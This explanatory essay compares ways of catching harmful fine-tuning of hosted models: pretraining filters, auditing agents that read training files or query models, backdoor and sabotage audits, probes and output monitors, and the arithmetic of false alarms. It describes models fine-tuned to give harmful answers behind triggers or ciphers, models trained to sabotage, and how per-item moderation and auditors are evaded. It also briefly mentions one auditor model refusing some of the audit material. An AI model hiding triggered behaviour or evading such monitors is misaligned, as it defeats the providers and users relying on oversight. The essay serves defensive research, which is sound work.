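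Mistakes in pretraining are far more expensive to correct. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that is

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²².

At the processor speed and prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one complete run would cost about $75,000. Claude Opus 5 trained on at least 18 times as many tokens and is presumably a much larger model, so repeating its pretraining because of a bad filter would cost far more. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rates controls during use as easy to modify and pretraining filters as moderately difficult to difficult. The paper's concern is censorship, and an output filter that is easy for a developer to fix is also easy for a government to change to block a political topic.

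The checks also fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use both on a hosted model. When Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, a model with less knowledge of the subject could have revealed less. Rathi and Radford add that filtering could make output moderation easier. A capable model that hasn't been trained on the answer to a dangerous question would have to work it out at length in writing, which would give a classifier much more text to judge.

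### What developers do

In practice, developers combine the checks. GovAI's survey of safeguards against extreme misuse, published in August 2026, lists pretraining filtering as one of five current practices, alongside safety training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and testing before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, also lists data filtering as a common way to limit what a model can do.

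It is much harder to find out how well a particular company filters. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

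According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. The model's developers found that this made it substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins.

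## When customers train a model, which check catches more?

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider has both the training file and the finished model before anyone uses it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much an auditor can learn from each. They had an AI agent audit the same fine-tuning jobs with different sets of tools, which makes it fairly easy to separate the effect of reading the data from the effect of testing the model.

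### Thirteen fine-tuning jobs

The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight harmful and five harmless. They confirmed beforehand that each of the eight would give dangerous answers if asked in the right way. Screening the training examples one by one would have been nearly useless, because OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none in most of the harmful files. In one of the others, it flagged only harmless passages, such as a reflection on people's fear of death. The researchers wanted difficult cases, so their results don't apply to cruder files that a classifier would stop.

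The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The more capable Claude Opus 4 refused some of the material because of its safeguards. Depending on its tools, the auditor could open training examples, get a summary of the whole file, run code, and ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning. It could also run a standard harm test, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, or adapt that test to what it found in the file.

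Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, the researchers audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. They then compared how many audits of harmful models reached a score that about 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models also reached.

| What the auditor could do | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives | AUROC |
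|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Run the standard harm test | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Read the data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Read the data and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus the standard harm test | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the harm test | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
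| Every tool | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At the stricter threshold, reading the data did only slightly better than the standard harm test, succeeding in 37 of 160 audits, compared with 31. At the 5% threshold, it did clearly better. Questioning the models without having seen the data was hardly better than guessing. The large improvement came when the auditor read the data and then used it to design the test.

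### The file tells the auditor what to ask

Suppose the tutoring company's model insults pupils only when they paste in a worksheet headed "Extension task". A tester who asks ordinary questions about fractions will see nothing wrong. An auditor who has read the training file will have noticed the heading and can try it in a prompt. The auditor still needs to test the model, because the file alone doesn't show whether the model learned to respond this way.

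One harmful model in the study gave harmful answers to 84% of the test requests when the auditor adapted the test to the training file, but to only 10% with ordinary instructions. The original model gave none on the adapted test. For a second harmful model, the rates were 31% and under 1%. A provider that ran only a fixed set of questions, as Microsoft and OpenAI do after their file checks, would probably have released the second model.

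This method depends on the file containing a usable clue. The auditor did worst on a case of subliminal learning, where the file has no such clue. When it did flag that case, it often did so because it wrongly suspected a different problem.

### Why more tools did not always help

The 4.2% is the strangest figure in the table. Adding a summary of the file seems to have made the audit much worse, and letting the auditor run code seems to have fixed it. But the two sets of tools did almost equally well at 5% false positives, so most of the difference probably comes from how the auditor scored one or two harmless jobs.

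With every tool, a threshold of 9 flagged one of the 100 harmless audits. The 56.2% is fragile because, if a second harmless audit had scored 9, the researchers would have had to raise the threshold to 10 and count every harmful model that scored 9 as missed. One false alarm in 100 is also consistent with an actual false positive rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and these 100 audits covered only five models. A provider would also have to choose its threshold before seeing the scores.

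Tools can also fail to help for other reasons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating agent 13 sets of tools and 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that produced accurate evidence when used on their own often didn't improve the agent's conclusions. The agent might use a tool too little, miss useful evidence among irrelevant results, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

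More tools also made the auditor better at finding faults in harmless jobs. It gave high scores to a model trained on protein data on the grounds that the model might supply false medical information. Another harmless file contained insecure code written for teaching, which an attacker could conceivably misuse. A model trained on text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful or coherent.

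Some of these alarms were arguably correct. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals. After such training, a model listed ways to destroy property when the auditor asked in an unusual way, while the original model refused. Egler and colleagues call such a job benign because the customer means no harm, but a provider might still want to know that the model has become less safe. They also point out that a strong enough auditor can get a harmful answer out of almost any model. Newer auditors should therefore be better at detecting harmful jobs, but may also find more problems in harmless ones.

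### What the rates mean for 10,000 jobs

Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 50 of them are harmful. With every tool, the auditor would catch

0.562 × 50 ≈ 28

harmful jobs and miss 22. It would also flag

0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100

harmless ones. Of the 128 flags, 28 (22%) would be right. The provider couldn't reasonably reject every flagged job, so someone would have to review them, if the customers' contracts allow anyone to open the files.

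Nobody has published the true share of harmful jobs, and the result depends heavily on it. If 500 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, about 75% of the flags would be right, but if only five were, fewer than 3% would be. The false positive rate matters just as much. With 50 harmful jobs and a rate of 5%, the auditor would flag about 500 harmless jobs, and if it caught no more harmful ones, only about 5% of its flags would be right. However, the researchers deliberately included difficult harmless jobs, so a typical customer's file might cause fewer false alarms.

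Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit that read the data and questioned the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The researchers could therefore afford to run ten audits per model and have another agent read the results, investigate further and give a final score. This process caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives, whereas a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. Using it on 10,000 jobs would cost at least $100,000.

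### Newer audits, with and without the file

Combining evidence from many conversations doesn't always work so well. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's own audits. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, and a human researcher then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

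The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when software summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

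Other researchers have tried to audit a model without its training file, which would help when a customer won't let the provider read it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on also works on new models fine-tuned from the same original, including in quite different ways.

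The researchers tested the add-on on nine models that someone could have trained covertly through a fine-tuning service to comply with harmful requests. Software turned each model's answers into five guesses about what the model had learned. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The 57.8% isn't comparable with the 56.2% from the earlier study. The add-on often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, and the researchers describe its false positive rate as high.

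The model's internal activity can also reveal what was in the file. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes this activity enough to reveal the subject. This is useful for an audit, but a bank that has forbidden its provider to read a file about a merger may object, because the provider could still learn the subject from the model.

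In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compared two ways of looking for a hidden change in a very small code-writing model. A language model that read a one-page summary of how the weights had changed flagged 40 of 47 bad models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The same language model flagged 46 of the 47 when it read a comparison of outputs from before and after fine-tuning. On models fine-tuned with low-rank training, reading the weights caught none of 48 and comparing outputs caught 41.

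Bulut also gave the reviewer a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. When the statement said that the suspicious change was intentional, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. A statement like this could have prevented the false alarm about insecure code for teaching. But in Bulut's experiment, the team checking the model wrote the statement, whereas a provider would have to trust the customer's.

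Ordinary effects of fine-tuning can easily look like signs of harm. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of reading what fine-tuning had changed. They also trained harmless models on the same prompts as the harmful ones but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the harmless models. Every method they tested failed on some harmful models, particularly ones designed to evade it.

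Tests that use equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can be misleading too. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a way to find hidden behaviours by feeding a model's outputs back to it, without knowing which prompts trigger them. The method caught 23 of 120 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 120 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags were right. If the same rates applied to 10,000 jobs with 50 harmful ones, it would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 166, so under 6% of its flags would be right.

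### Moderating a fine-tuned model in use

All these audits examine a model rather than its live traffic. Egler and colleagues wanted to stop harmful models before release and left monitoring models in use to future work, so their study can't show whether output moderation would have caught more of the eight harmful models.

The closest experiment is by Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on ordinary data and some to answer harmful requests in disguised form. They compared four monitors that could check incoming requests. The table gives each monitor's worst and best results across seven kinds of disguise and seven ordinary datasets.

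| Monitor | Disguised harmful requests caught | Accuracy on the ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| A separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| A probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The fine-tuned model did surprisingly well at checking itself, but a provider shouldn't rely on this, because the customer's data could train the model to give the wrong verdict. The probe is more promising. Fine-tuning can make a probe less accurate, but this one was trained on several fine-tuned models at once and still worked on models that weren't in its training set.

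However, every disguised request in the test was harmful, so a probe that reacted only to the disguise would have scored just as well. Such a probe would also block harmless customers whose data looked similar. The researchers tested only one family of attack and did not test attackers who knew about the probe. When they trained the probe only on plain text, it had trouble with disguised requests, so it needed some disguised examples in advance.

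*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a live monitor that doesn't need such examples or the training file. It calculates how fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags requests that activate those changes unusually strongly. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that, in its best result, the monitor stopped 100% of the requests that set off a hidden behaviour, with a false positive rate below 1%.

Another option is to build the check into the model. *MetaDefense* (2025) describes a model that checks its own answers while writing them. On a small Llama 2 model whose fine-tuning data was 10% harmful, the built-in check let far fewer attacks succeed than Llama Guard, a separate filter that checks only complete answers. The built-in check also used half the memory.

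Error rates are measured per job in audits and per request in live monitors. With a false positive rate of 1%, an audit flags one harmless job in 100 for review, while a live monitor blocks one harmless request in 100, which would be about 1,000 a day for the tutoring model.

Detection adds up differently as well. Suppose a monitor catches only 10% of harmful requests, and a customer sends 20 of them. If each request has an independent chance of being caught, the monitor will catch at least one with probability

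1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A mediocre monitor could therefore catch most harmful customers eventually, though some of their requests would already have succeeded. But if the monitor can't detect a particular disguise at all, it will miss every request that uses it.

### Adding a second check

A provider can audit each job before release and also moderate the outputs afterwards. How much the second check adds depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches:

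combined detection rate = d + (1 − d) × c

Here d is the audit's detection rate, and c is the second check's detection rate on the harmful jobs the audit misses.

Suppose the audit catches 56.2% of harmful jobs, and the output filter catches 50% of all harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter's figures are invented, because nobody has measured both checks on the same jobs. If the two checks' errors are independent, the filter also catches 50% of the harmful jobs that the audit missed, so the combined rate is 0.562 + 0.438 × 0.5 ≈ 78%. If both checks tend to miss the same jobs, c will be lower. The table applies this to the 10,000 jobs and assumes throughout that the two checks' false alarms are independent.

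| Share of the audit's misses that the filter catches | Harmful jobs caught, out of 50 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent errors) | 39 | 198 | 16% |
| 20% | 32 | 198 | 14% |
| 0% (the filter catches nothing new) | 28 | 198 | 12% |

In the last row, the provider has nearly doubled its false alarms and gained nothing.

The two checks probably miss some of the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that estimates that assume independent errors are unreliable when models share errors. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking one item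 at a time has a basic weakness, whether the items are training examples or live requests.

OpenAI's moderation tool found nothing in most of the harmful training files that Egler and colleagues used, and it caught almost none of the disguised requests in the live experiment. Running it on both the file and the traffic would therefore add very little protection against this kind of misuse. Pairing an audit of the whole file with a probe makes more sense, because they use different evidence and each caught harmful models that the moderation tool missed. It is still unknown whether the audit and the probe miss different training jobs.

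The provider could also suspend a model automatically when both checks flag the job, and send jobs with a single flag to a reviewer. If their errors were independent, the audit and the filter would both flag about 14 of the 50 harmful jobs and only one of the 9,950 harmless ones, which might be accurate enough for automatic suspension. But some harmless jobs can trigger both checks. For example, a charity's crisis-line transcripts might look dangerous to an auditor and also set off a filter for self-harm. The provider would need to measure how often this happens before suspending anyone's model without a review.
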